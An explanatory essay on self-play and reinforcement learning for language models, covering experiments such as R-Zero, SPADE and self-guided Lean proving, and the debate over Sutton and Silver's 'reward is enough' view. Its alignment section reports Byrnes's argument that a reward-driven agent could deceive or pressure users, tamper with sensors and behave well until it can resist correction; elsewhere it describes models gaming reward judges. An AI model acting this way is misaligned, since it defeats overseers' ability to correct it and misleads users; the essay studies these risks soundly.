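Language models can practise on games without a proposer. In SPIRAL (2025), copies of a language model play simple zero-sum games in text, such as tic-tac-toe and a version of poker with three cards. The rules determine the winner, so the reward doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. SPIRAL reports gains of up to 10% on eight reasoning benchmarks. A plausible explanation is that the games reward habits, such as listing the possible cases, that a pretrained model can also use in mathematics.

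Language models can also learn from programs descended from AlphaZero. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained MuZero-like programs on board games and recorded their searches, including the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply by the opponent. They replayed the moves to check each record, turned the records into written explanations and trained a language model on them. The model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in games left out of training rose from 15% to 45%. The language model never played against itself, and the size of the gains depended on the pretrained model. The result suggests that game experience can help with mathematics if the model already knows the mathematics from pretraining.

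Self-play can also generate programming practice. In Self-play SWE-RL, a 2025 system from Meta, a model inserts bugs into real software, with tests that define each bug, and then learns to repair them. The model improved by about ten percentage points on a benchmark of real programming issues, even though those issues came with written descriptions and its practice bugs did not. The training used no human-written bug reports, but it still relied on software written entirely by people.

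Negotiation is harder to learn through self-play than chess is, because the guarantee behind self-play in chess depends on the game being zero-sum, and negotiation usually isn't. Liao, Tomlin and Klein tested self-play in 2024 on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players discuss how to divide items that each values differently. They could reward players for their own points, for the joint total or for beating the other player. After each round of self-play, they trained the model on its better-scoring conversations. The trained models did much better than the original, including with human partners. In Hanabi, however, agents trained from scratch had developed private conventions that failed with partners they hadn't trained with. A pretrained model already negotiates in English, which probably helps it stay compatible with people.

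Language Self-Play, another 2025 system, extends the idea to general instructions. One model both writes instructions and follows them, and it gets a higher reward for writing instructions when the answers score badly. This requires a way to score open-ended answers, and AI judges are easily misled. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested judges on 150 pairs of answers in which the worse one was longer, more elaborately formatted or more confident in tone. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer in 54% of cases, barely more than chance. A written list of criteria raised this to 75%. Their survey of the field found that most self-play research has used tasks that a program can check.

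Self-play for robots usually takes place in a simulator. DeepMind trained small humanoid robots to play one-on-one football in simulation against earlier versions of themselves, then transferred the policy to real robots without further training. Skild AI, a robotics company, says it has also produced robot football through self-play, but a demonstration can't establish how much human design went into the simulator and the rewards.

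### Why the loops stall

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. In each round, they trained first the proposer and then the solver. The table gives results for 500 mathematics problems that were not used in training, with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
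|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

In ordinary RL on fixed questions, accuracy on the first attempt often keeps rising while the range of problems the model can solve shrinks. Here, both measures fell after the fourth round. Performance also rose, plateaued and then declined with five other methods that train models on their own output.

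The proposer's reward is part of the problem. Rewarding difficulty encourages long, convoluted tasks, which can be hard without teaching the solver anything useful. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's proposer tended instead to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

Training can also stall when the solver's attempts become so alike that it solves each problem either every time or never. Absolute Zero's formula gives the proposer no reward in either case, so the proposer has nothing to learn from. R-Zero's voting makes the loss of variety worse, since it rewards the solver for repeating its most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

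Wang and colleagues looked for a sign that a loop is about to decline. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how well it predicted the next round's:

information gain = prediction error on the new round − prediction error on the old round

If the small model's error is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new data, the gain is 0.3. A gain near zero means that the new round contains little that the old one didn't. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked. Across all six methods, the gain became low one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping when the gain had stayed low for two rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a percentage point of what stopping at the best round would have achieved.

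This is a useful warning sign, but a high gain doesn't guarantee useful data. If the proposer started writing random symbols, the small model would predict them badly and the measured gain would rise.

Stopping early preserves the improvement but doesn't extend it. Bringing in outside material can be a way to continue. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model reads documents from a large text collection and writes practice environments as Python programs, including the rules and the reward, with a hint for each environment. The reward for the environment-writing role is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it. If the solver averages 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible or if the solver masters it without the hint, because in both cases the hint doesn't raise the score.

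With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight tests than the best method that used a fixed set of environments. SPADE and R-Few suggest that self-play lasts longer when human writing continues to guide the proposer, much as human games guided AlphaStar and Diplodocus.

### Self-guided self-play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to keep the proposer useful for much longer. They gave their system a fixed set of 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean and measured how many it could eventually prove. Copies of one pretrained model fill three roles:

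- The Conjecturer sees a statement that the system has not yet proved, and writes a related but simpler one.
- The Solver makes eight attempts to prove each original and each new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
- The Guide scores each new statement from 0 to 1. A high score means that the statement is relevant to the unsolved one and clearly expressed.

The Solver learns from its correct proofs, but only on statements that it proves in at most half of its attempts. The Guide stays fixed. The Conjecturer learns from the following reward:

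reward = difficulty score × Guide's score

If the Solver proves a new statement in a share s of its attempts, the difficulty score is 1 − s, except that it is zero if every attempt fails or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of that round. For example, if two of the eight attempts succeed, the difficulty score is 0.75. If the Guide scores the statement 0.8, the Conjecturer's reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the statement is convoluted and the Guide scores it 0.1, the reward is 0.075.

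The researchers used the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion weights. After about 200 rounds, it had proved more of the statements than the version with 671 billion weights proved in four attempts at each. By then, the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and had trained on its successes, so the comparison doesn't show that it had become better at mathematics in general.

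The comparison with RL alone is fairer. Bailey and colleagues tested three RL methods and chose the best one. They then fitted the kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues had used for RL on language models. The ceiling for self-guided self-play was 7% higher than for RL alone, and the system passed the RL ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that the RL run never solved. This is good evidence that self-play can get further than repeated practice on the same problems, but the ceilings are extrapolations, and the researchers treat differences of less than 1.1% with caution.

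They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete system | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| Without the Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| With a Conjecturer that doesn't learn | Worse than without the Guide, but better than RL alone |
| Without the Guide or the unsolved statements | No better than RL alone |

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer collapsed. Over 80% of its statements eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the original statements, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The Solver proved more of these statements than before, but this did not help it with the original ones. With the Guide, the new statements stayed about as short as the originals. For one unsolved statement about the sides of a triangle, the Conjecturer proposed a version in which the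 sides were already in order of length, which is a useful case to prove first.

But the collapse lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 percentage points, and the version without the Guide still did much better than RL alone. Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved statements mattered more. With a fixed Conjecturer, which AlphaProof also uses, the Solver ran short of useful practice as it mastered the kinds of statement the Conjecturer produced.

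The choice of RL method for the Solver was equally important. With CISPO, the Solver's answers quickly lost variety, and most statements ended up with a success rate of 0 or 100%. The Conjecturer then received almost no reward, and the whole system did no better than CISPO alone.

Human work entered this system in several places. The model had already had extensive RL training on Lean proofs, and the original statements were translations of human problems. The researchers also read the generated statements during a long test run and adjusted the Guide's instructions whenever they noticed a flaw. The result supports the weak thesis in a field where a program can check every answer. It provides little evidence about new problems or other subjects, because the researchers counted proofs from a fixed set of training problems.

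### When a prover can keep improving

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask under what conditions such a loop would keep growing. They represent all theorems as points in a network. A line joins two theorems if any prover of a given type would succeed on both at almost the same rate. The proposer moves from theorems the prover can already prove to their neighbours, and the prover then trains on those neighbours.

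Growth depends on how well connected the network is. For any finite set of theorems, Chen and Li require that:

lines leading out of the set ≥ (total line-ends at theorems in the set) / κ

If κ is 10, at least a tenth of the line-ends must belong to lines that lead outside. The prover then always has plenty of new theorems within reach, and the number it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At 10% growth per round, for example, 1,000 theorems would become about 117,000 after 50 rounds. The proof also requires the prover to learn nearly every theorem it trains on, with a failure rate below 0.5% when κ is 10.

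The condition fails if a large group of theorems has only a few links to the rest, because a prover might then master one branch of mathematics and almost never reach another. The theorem describes what sustained growth would require, but nobody has shown that real mathematics meets the condition for real provers.

Even exponential growth might have little value, because a prover could learn endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the prover knows. Two provers that know equally many theorems can differ greatly on this measure if one has stayed in a single area. Chen and Li propose a method for choosing nearby theorems that increases variety, which addresses the same problem as Bailey and colleagues' Guide.

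### What a closed loop can add

A common objection to self-play is that a system can't get more information out of itself than it already contains. In one sense this is correct. AlphaZero's final network is completely determined by its code, the rules of the game and the random numbers used in training, so by the standard mathematical definitions it contains no information beyond what they contain.

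But knowing the rules of Go isn't enough for a person, or a computer with limited time, to play well. AlphaZero used an enormous amount of computation to work out some of the consequences of the rules, and stored them in a network that it can use within a fraction of a second. With unlimited computing power, this would be unnecessary, since a program could try every possible game before each move.

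*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* uses a measure that takes these limits into account. For a learner with a fixed size and a fixed amount of computation, the shortest description of some data has two parts:

description length = size of the best model the learner can use + what the model still can't predict

The learnable information is the size of that best model. A string of zeros has very little because a tiny model predicts it perfectly, and random digits have very little because no model can predict them better than chance. Records of strong Go games have much more because a learner can keep improving its predictions by discovering more about the game.

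A closed loop, in which a proposer sets problems for a solver, can create learnable information when setting a problem is easier than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product takes much longer. The proposer can therefore supply both the problem and its answer without being able to solve the problem itself. If the problem is far too hard for the solver, the answer looks random to it and it learns nothing.

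Liu, Qi and colleagues estimated learnable information in a small reproduction of Absolute Zero. Problems that asked for a missing program contained much more learnable information than problems that asked for a missing input or output. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of growing steadily. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a lasting loop needs a proposer and verifier that improve with the solver, a model whose capacity grows, and a way to seek out new material. Their experiments were small and tested only part of this proposal. They also warn that the measure is new and that learnable information isn't always useful for a given task.

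AlphaZero's success shows that the objection doesn't rule out great improvement in a closed loop. But however long AlphaZero trained, it could not learn which openings Kasparov preferred, because the rules of chess don't determine this. Language models start with far more information than AlphaZero did, and self-play can help them work out the consequences of that information. The loop can also correct the model's mistakes when Python or Lean is the verifier, but a mistake that most of the model's answers share will remain when the verifier is the model's own majority vote.

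### Pretraining from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to pretraining. Two networks start with random weights. One, the generator, writes short computer programs, and the other, the learner, tries to predict their output. Neither trains on text, images or any other data collected from the world.

The programs run on a simulated universal machine, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and every string of instructions is a valid program. Its simplicity keeps human knowledge about language or images out of the system, though its designers chose the instructions.

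Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers' procedure collects new programs from the generator, slightly altered versions of earlier successes and some old programs.
2. The machine runs the programs, and each one produces a sequence of numbers from 0 to 255.
3. The learner trains to predict each number from those before it, as a language model does with words. The generator trains by RL to write more useful programs.

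Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict. A program can easily achieve this by adding random numbers, from which the learner gains nothing. They therefore chose a reward based on learning progress. It compares the change a sequence would make to the learner's weights with the way those weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far:

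reward = |change from this sequence · recent movement of the weights|

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results. The full formula also rescales each weight by the size of its typical updates. Suppose a learner has two weights that recently changed by 2 and 0. A sequence that would change them by 1 and 1 gets a reward of 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. Random numbers might change them by 0 and 5, for a reward of 2 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0. A sequence that the learner already predicts well hardly changes the weights, so its reward is close to zero.

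Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that produce powers of three, the Fibonacci numbers (each number is the sum of the previous two), and values of quadratic and cubic formulas. When the researchers drew 164 million programs at random, they found none of these sequences, only simple ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7.

They then tested the learner on real data without any further training. This included web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code, all converted to numbers from 0 to 255. The prediction error fell with compute according to a power law:

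error = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute used for self-play, E is the level at which the error would eventually settle, and A and α are constants that depend on the kind of data. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much compute reduced the part of the error above E by about 25%. For melodies, α was 0.249, and the reduction was about 44%. These exponents are similar to or slightly higher than those for models trained directly on real data. But E is larger without real data, so the error would settle at a higher level despite the similar rate of improvement.

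Learning from randomly drawn programs improved the predictions much more slowly, so training the generator was important. Training on artificial sentences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

This experiment is the closest so far to a test of the strong thesis. The networks started from random weights and trained without human examples. They got better at predicting very different kinds of data and kept improving as compute increased.

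This result is still very far from general ability. The largest networks had fewer than 25 million weights, while the model DeepSeek used for R1-Zero had 671 billion. Most of the evidence concerns prediction error, and a model can predict letters a little better without being able to answer a question. The learner did pick up some simple tasks from examples, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, but these are far easier than what people use language models for.

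Real data also influenced the experiment indirectly. The researchers chose the learning rate and other settings that gave the best predictions on web text and DNA. They also chose the reward formula after trying several others. RL trained only the generator, while the learner used ordinary prediction, so the result is more direct evidence for self-play as a source of training data than for RL as a route to ability.

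No amount of compute would give the learner facts about the world. A universal machine can produce the Fibonacci numbers, but nothing in its output identifies the capital of France or the effects of a drug. Cowsik and colleagues accept this and don't regard their method as a replacement for real data. A larger system of this kind would have to get such facts from human records or by interacting with the world.

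Self-play might still be a useful first stage before ordinary pretraining. When then trained on real data, a network that had been through self-play needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in final prediction error was much smaller, and the comparison leaves out the compute spent on self-play. The researchers regard this compute as a one-time investment because many later models could start from the same network.

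## The case for extending the line to everything, and the objections, 2019–2026

No experiment has tested what RL would do with a thousand times more compute, or in an environment as varied as the real world. People who expect RL to produce general ability therefore rely on broader arguments, most of which come from Richard Sutton and David Silver. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, and he supervised Silver's doctorate.

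### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation outperforms it. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if the available compute were fixed, when it becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

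Chess and Go are two of Sutton's examples. In speech recognition, programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s. In computer vision, deep networks replaced programs that searched for edges and simple shapes. He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and that researchers should build in only the ability to make discoveries, not the discoveries themselves.

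The essay supports the second and third premises of the argument from the lineage, but it claims only that general methods outperform hand-built ones. A general method can outperform every hand-built one at a task and still do the task badly, so this pattern doesn't show how capable general methods will become.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people still design the networks and choose the training data. Vision networks, for example, apply the same calculation to every part of an image because their designers knew that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. On this view, human ingenuity has moved to a different part of the work, though Sutton's essay allows for a few general assumptions of this kind.

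The growth of compute also depends on more than cheaper chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that over the past decade compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 58-fold, 9,500-fold and 59,000-fold. Cheaper hardware, the cause Sutton emphasises, is by far the smallest of the three. Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year forever, and better algorithms have mostly required human research. But much of that research improved general methods, which is what Sutton recommends.

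### Whether pretraining confirms the lesson

Many people regard LLMs as the best confirmation of Sutton's essay. No linguist wrote the grammar that an LLM uses, and the same training method works for poetry and programming. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* treats every neural network as an example of Sutton's lesson and credits scale for each advance from GPT-2 to GPT-6.

Sutton is much less sure. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another example of built-in human knowledge helping at first and losing later.

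The examples in Sutton's essay support the first reading. Statistical speech recognition learned from recordings of people, and vision networks learned from photographs that people had labelled. Sutton counts both as successes for general methods, so a method can learn from human data and still count as general. By the same standard, pretraining confirms the lesson.

The strong thesis needs more than this, because it claims that human data is unnecessary. Among Sutton's examples, only the games provide evidence for that. His LLM prediction would gain support if LLMs stopped improving for lack of new text while agents trained from scratch kept improving on a wide range of tasks.

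### Reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, offer an explanation of how general ability could arise from a single goal. Their argument has four steps:

1. The natural world puts many different obstacles between an agent and its reward.
2. Overcoming them takes perception, memory, planning, language and other abilities.
3. Behaviour that collects as much reward as possible must therefore show these abilities, even if nobody asked for them separately.
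4. A powerful enough RL agent in such a world will learn this behaviour.

A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location. The reward can be very simple. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble might first pick them up on a beach, then learn how tides move them, quarry new ones and eventually set up a company to collect more. AlphaZero is the main real example, since it learned openings, endgames and attack from a reward given only for winning.

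Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The objection has some force, because any behaviour can be described as maximising some reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are making the stronger claim that one simple reward produces many abilities nobody specified. That claim can be tested, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents provide some support for it, though their skills transferred poorly to new tasks.

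Bacteria are also evidence against the third step. They live in the same world as people and reproduce extremely well without language or planning. A defender can answer that a bacterium lacks the capacity to learn such things, and that the argument concerns much more powerful learners. But then a rich environment isn't enough by itself, and the design of the learner matters too.

The fourth step is harder to accept than the third. Founding a company may be the best way to collect pebbles, but an agent learns by improving on what it already does. If it gathers 100 pebbles a day by hand, it loses 100 points each day it spends studying geology, and it has no experience from which to learn that the loss is worthwhile. This is the problem of Montezuma's Revenge on a much larger scale. Silver and colleagues present this step as a conjecture, and they note that people could construct artificial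 environments in which learning would fail.

"Reward is enough" also uses "generalisation" in an unusual sense, to mean coping with new situations while pursuing the same reward in one continuing environment. An agent trained to collect pebbles could generalise very well in this sense and still be no help to someone who wants a disease cured.

### One reward or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that maximising reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They object to combining every goal into a single number, a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a scalar can represent several goals as a weighted sum, but maximising such a sum can't select some reasonable compromises.

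Suppose a care robot looks after two people and has three possible plans for the day:

| Plan | Benefit to first person | Benefit to second person | Sum with equal weights of ½ | Smaller benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Many people would choose C because it neglects nobody. But if the first person has weight w and the second has 1 − w, plans A, B and C score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so C never scores highest, whatever the weights.

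However, the robot would choose C if its reward were the smaller of the two benefits, which is also a single number. The example therefore shows a weakness of weighted sums, and most of the problem disappears if the reward can be a more complicated formula. Some preferences still cannot be represented by a single number, such as one in which any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed, when both vary continuously. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that designers will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than to find one formula that captures everything they care about.

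Separate rewards also help an agent adjust when its goals change. Suppose a delivery robot estimates that one route scores 8 for speed and 2 for safety, while another scores 3 and 9. With equal weights, the averages are 5 and 6, so it takes the second route. If its owner raises the weight on speed to 0.8, the averages become 6.8 and 4.2, and the robot can switch to the first route immediately. A robot that had stored only the original averages would have to learn again from new experience. This matters for general ability because real work often involves changing priorities.

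Vamplew and colleagues find the same separation in animals. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours, and the value the brain places on food depends on how hungry the animal is. This suggests that several rewards are useful, but it doesn't show that a machine with one reward would fail.

### Possible in principle

There is a mathematical case that maximising reward is sufficient for general intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's average performance over all tasks a computer can simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

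intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × expected reward in the environment

The sum covers every such environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates a given environment. An environment whose K is 10 has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose K is 20, about one in a million.

Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, has completely general ability, maximises a scalar reward, and achieves the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI exactly, and a rough approximation could be useless. Genewein and colleagues use it as an upper limit on machine intelligence and stress that current practice remains far from the theory.

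Silver and colleagues point out that reproductive success can be seen as a reward, and that evolution eventually produced human intelligence by maximising it. This took more than half a billion years from the first animals with nervous systems, with vast numbers of animals living and dying in parallel. An engineer can choose better rewards and learning rules than evolution had, but nobody knows how much of this trial and error that would save.

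A proof of sufficiency would not make the strong thesis useful, because the thesis could be correct even if the necessary compute exceeded what people could ever build. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They do address the worry that a reward contains too little information, which Toby Ord later developed in detail for language models. They reply that an agent can also learn by predicting what it will observe and by watching others. EfficientZero's results support the first part of this reply, since learning to predict the screen greatly reduced the practice it needed. Watching others works too, but if the others are people, their knowledge becomes part of the training.

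### The era of experience

The 2021 article left open how to build such an agent. Silver and Sutton address this in their 2025 manifesto. They believe that high-quality human data that can still improve a strong system has nearly run out, and they propose four changes to how AI systems learn.

The first is to replace short conversations with a continuous stream of experience. An education agent could follow a student for years, notice gaps in their knowledge and change its teaching methods. The second is to let agents act outside conversation, for example by operating a computer, a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

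The third change concerns rewards. In RLHF, a person usually judges an answer before anyone knows what would happen if someone acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this prejudgement limits an agent to strategies that people already appreciate. They want grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake, not from an expert who has only read the recipe. Some professional commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake, and a human judge might have marked it down, but AlphaGo's win showed that its play was good.

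Finally, agents would plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and could reason in ways that don't resemble human thought. A health agent might predict how a user's sleep would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast. Silver and Sutton note that an AI trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. To get beyond them, it would have needed to make predictions and test them by experiment.

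The supporters' best argument is that the world contains many usable reward signals, such as exam results, profits and error rates, because this addresses the lack of a clear reward outside games. Silver and Sutton also claim that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a sufficient basis for superhuman capability. The evidence for this claim is much weaker, since their main examples are mathematics and code, where feedback is fast and reliable.

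Real signals are often slow and noisy. Suppose a user's resting heart rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, and a new exercise plan lowers it by 1 beat on average. Even if the days are independent, the agent needs about 200 days with each plan before the difference is twice its standard error:

standard error = 5 × √(2 / 200) = 0.5

An agent that advises thousands of people could find the average effect of an exercise plan much sooner, but it still wouldn't know which plan suits a particular user. A pretrained model has an advantage because it starts with what doctors and athletes have written about exercise. Silver and Sutton recognise the problem of slow feedback, and suggest that the time needed for real experiments may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

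Their claim that methods centred on human data and human judgement can't take agents beyond existing human knowledge also needs a qualification. AlphaEvolve found new algorithms with a language model whose weights stayed fixed, though it relied on an automatic evaluator. Grounded feedback may therefore be essential for discovery even when the model proposing solutions learned mostly from human data.

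### The alignment objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote a 2025 post titled *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* in reply to Silver and Sutton's plan for rewards adjusted by user feedback. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to.

Byrnes argues that an agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction has a reason to get satisfied feedback by any means that works, including deception and pressure. A fitness agent could likewise raise its reward by tampering with the step counter. Developers usually deal with such behaviour by changing the reward and training again, which works as long as they can detect the problem and the agent can't prevent the correction. A very capable agent could predict the correction and behave well until it can resist.

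He also warns against drawing comfort from today's chatbots, because he thinks much of their decent behaviour comes from imitating people during pretraining. The strong thesis attracts supporters because its agents would learn everything from their own rewards, but such agents would lack this source of safety.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They say that people could often correct a bad reward step by step, for example by changing it when they become concerned that a paperclip factory is using too many resources, but admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. Vamplew and colleagues had already compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. They recommend giving safety its own reward, so that an agent can recognise an unfamiliar conflict between goals and leave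 the decision to a person.

Byrnes's worry about alignment is greatest if RL agents become extremely capable, so it is not evidence that RL would fail to produce general ability. A flawed reward limits capability only when cheating is easier to learn than the skill itself. The agent then gets better at cheating, and further training may not produce the skill.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue these ideas. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported his departure from DeepMind in January 2026. Three months later, the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round any European company had raised. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc,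 2026).

Silver's hires give some idea of the technical plan. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who worked on AlphaStar and on using AI to discover RL algorithms, will lead reinforcement learning. Kahn infers from this appointment that the company will try to automate part of its own RL research, which DiscoRL has already shown is possible. Wojciech Czarnecki, whose work at DeepMind included agents that learned to cooperate and compete, will oversee the science team.

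Sequoia, which described the planned "superlearner", helped lead the investment, so its praise is poor evidence that the plan will work. Kahn's account from September 2026 covers staff, money and computing, but no experimental results. The investment mostly reflects confidence in Silver's record, which is exceptional in games.

### Oak Lab

Sutton has founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They also want agents that learn continuously from their own experience, but are sceptical of simulated experience. Sequoia Capital's page for the podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" and that Sutton thinks LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence.

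Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains many other people and computers. An agent can therefore never store a complete and final account of the world. It has to rely on approximations that suit its current situation and keep updating them as that situation changes.

If this is right, a fixed model will become outdated however large it is, and an agent trained in a simulator will learn the simulator's simplifications. This is a problem for Ineffable if it relies on simulators, as all of Silver's best-known systems did. But a simulator can be useful without representing the whole world. The program that learned to control plasma in a fusion reactor needed only an accurate model of the plasma. The objection is much stronger for an agent meant to work anywhere, because its designers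 can't know in advance which parts of the world they can leave out.

Continual learning is also technically difficult. A network that learns new tasks may lose its old skills (catastrophic forgetting), and it may gradually lose the ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity). Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta studied the second problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024) by training networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. In one experiment, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th task, about the same as a simple linear network's.

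They largely prevented this with continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small number of the network's least useful units to random values. This helps the network keep learning while preserving most of what it knows. Sutton now says that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The *Nature* experiments are good evidence about loss of plasticity, but they don't demonstrate a cure for forgetting, which is a separate problem. They also predate Oak Lab and used much smaller networks than today's leading models.

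Both companies therefore want agents to learn from experience, but they disagree about where useful experience can come from. Simulators provide it quickly and cheaply but leave out most of the world. An agent that learns in the real world avoids that problem but can't speed up its experience.

### LeCun and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long considered RL too inefficient to be the main source of intelligence. In a 2016 lecture he compared learning to a cake, in which learning to predict observations without labels was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. He estimated that prediction provides millions of bits of information per example, while a reward occasionally provides a few bits.

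LeCun discusses the reward-is-enough hypothesis in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), arguing that a system relying on reward alone needs far too many trials. He proposes that a system should instead learn how the world works mainly by watching, so that it can plan within its world model and try only a few actions in reality. He also doubts that scaling up LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence, so he rejects both the strong thesis and the usual version of the weak one.

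LeCun's and Silver's positions are closer than their slogans suggest, because both want agents that plan with a learned model of the world. They disagree about whether the model should come mostly from observation or from the pursuit of reward. DreamerV3's results favour LeCun, since its model relied more on reconstructing observations than on predicting rewards. But DreamerV3 still needed reward to learn which actions to take, and it learned from experience generated by its own actions.

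Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts that RL improves language models but thinks it is a very crude method. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he compared learning from a single final reward to sucking supervision through a straw. When the final answer is correct, training reinforces every step that led to it, including the wrong turns, as in R1-Zero's training. A person would think about which steps had helped after solving the same problem.

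One remedy is to have another language model judge each step. Karpathy described a case in which this seemed to work perfectly, until researchers found that the trained model was writing nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh" and the judge was giving it full marks. The case suggests that step-by-step rewards are unreliable when no program can check each step, though they work well when one can, as in simple arithmetic.

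Karpathy also rejects the comparison with animals that people often use to argue for learning from scratch. A newborn zebra can run soon after birth, so evolution must have provided most of that skill. He regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution, because it gives a model a useful starting point before RL. The analogy weakens the claim that random weights are a natural starting point, but it doesn't show that human text is the only good one. Networks pretrained through self-play from random weights, for example, later learned more quickly from real data.

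### Pretrained models with RL

Other researchers think that pretraining followed by RL is nearly sufficient for most office work. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic made this case in an interview with Patel in May 2025. Douglas argued that RL with the right feedback had brought language models to expert level in competitive programming and mathematics. Both thought that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work within about five years if developers collected enough suitable data for each kind of job.

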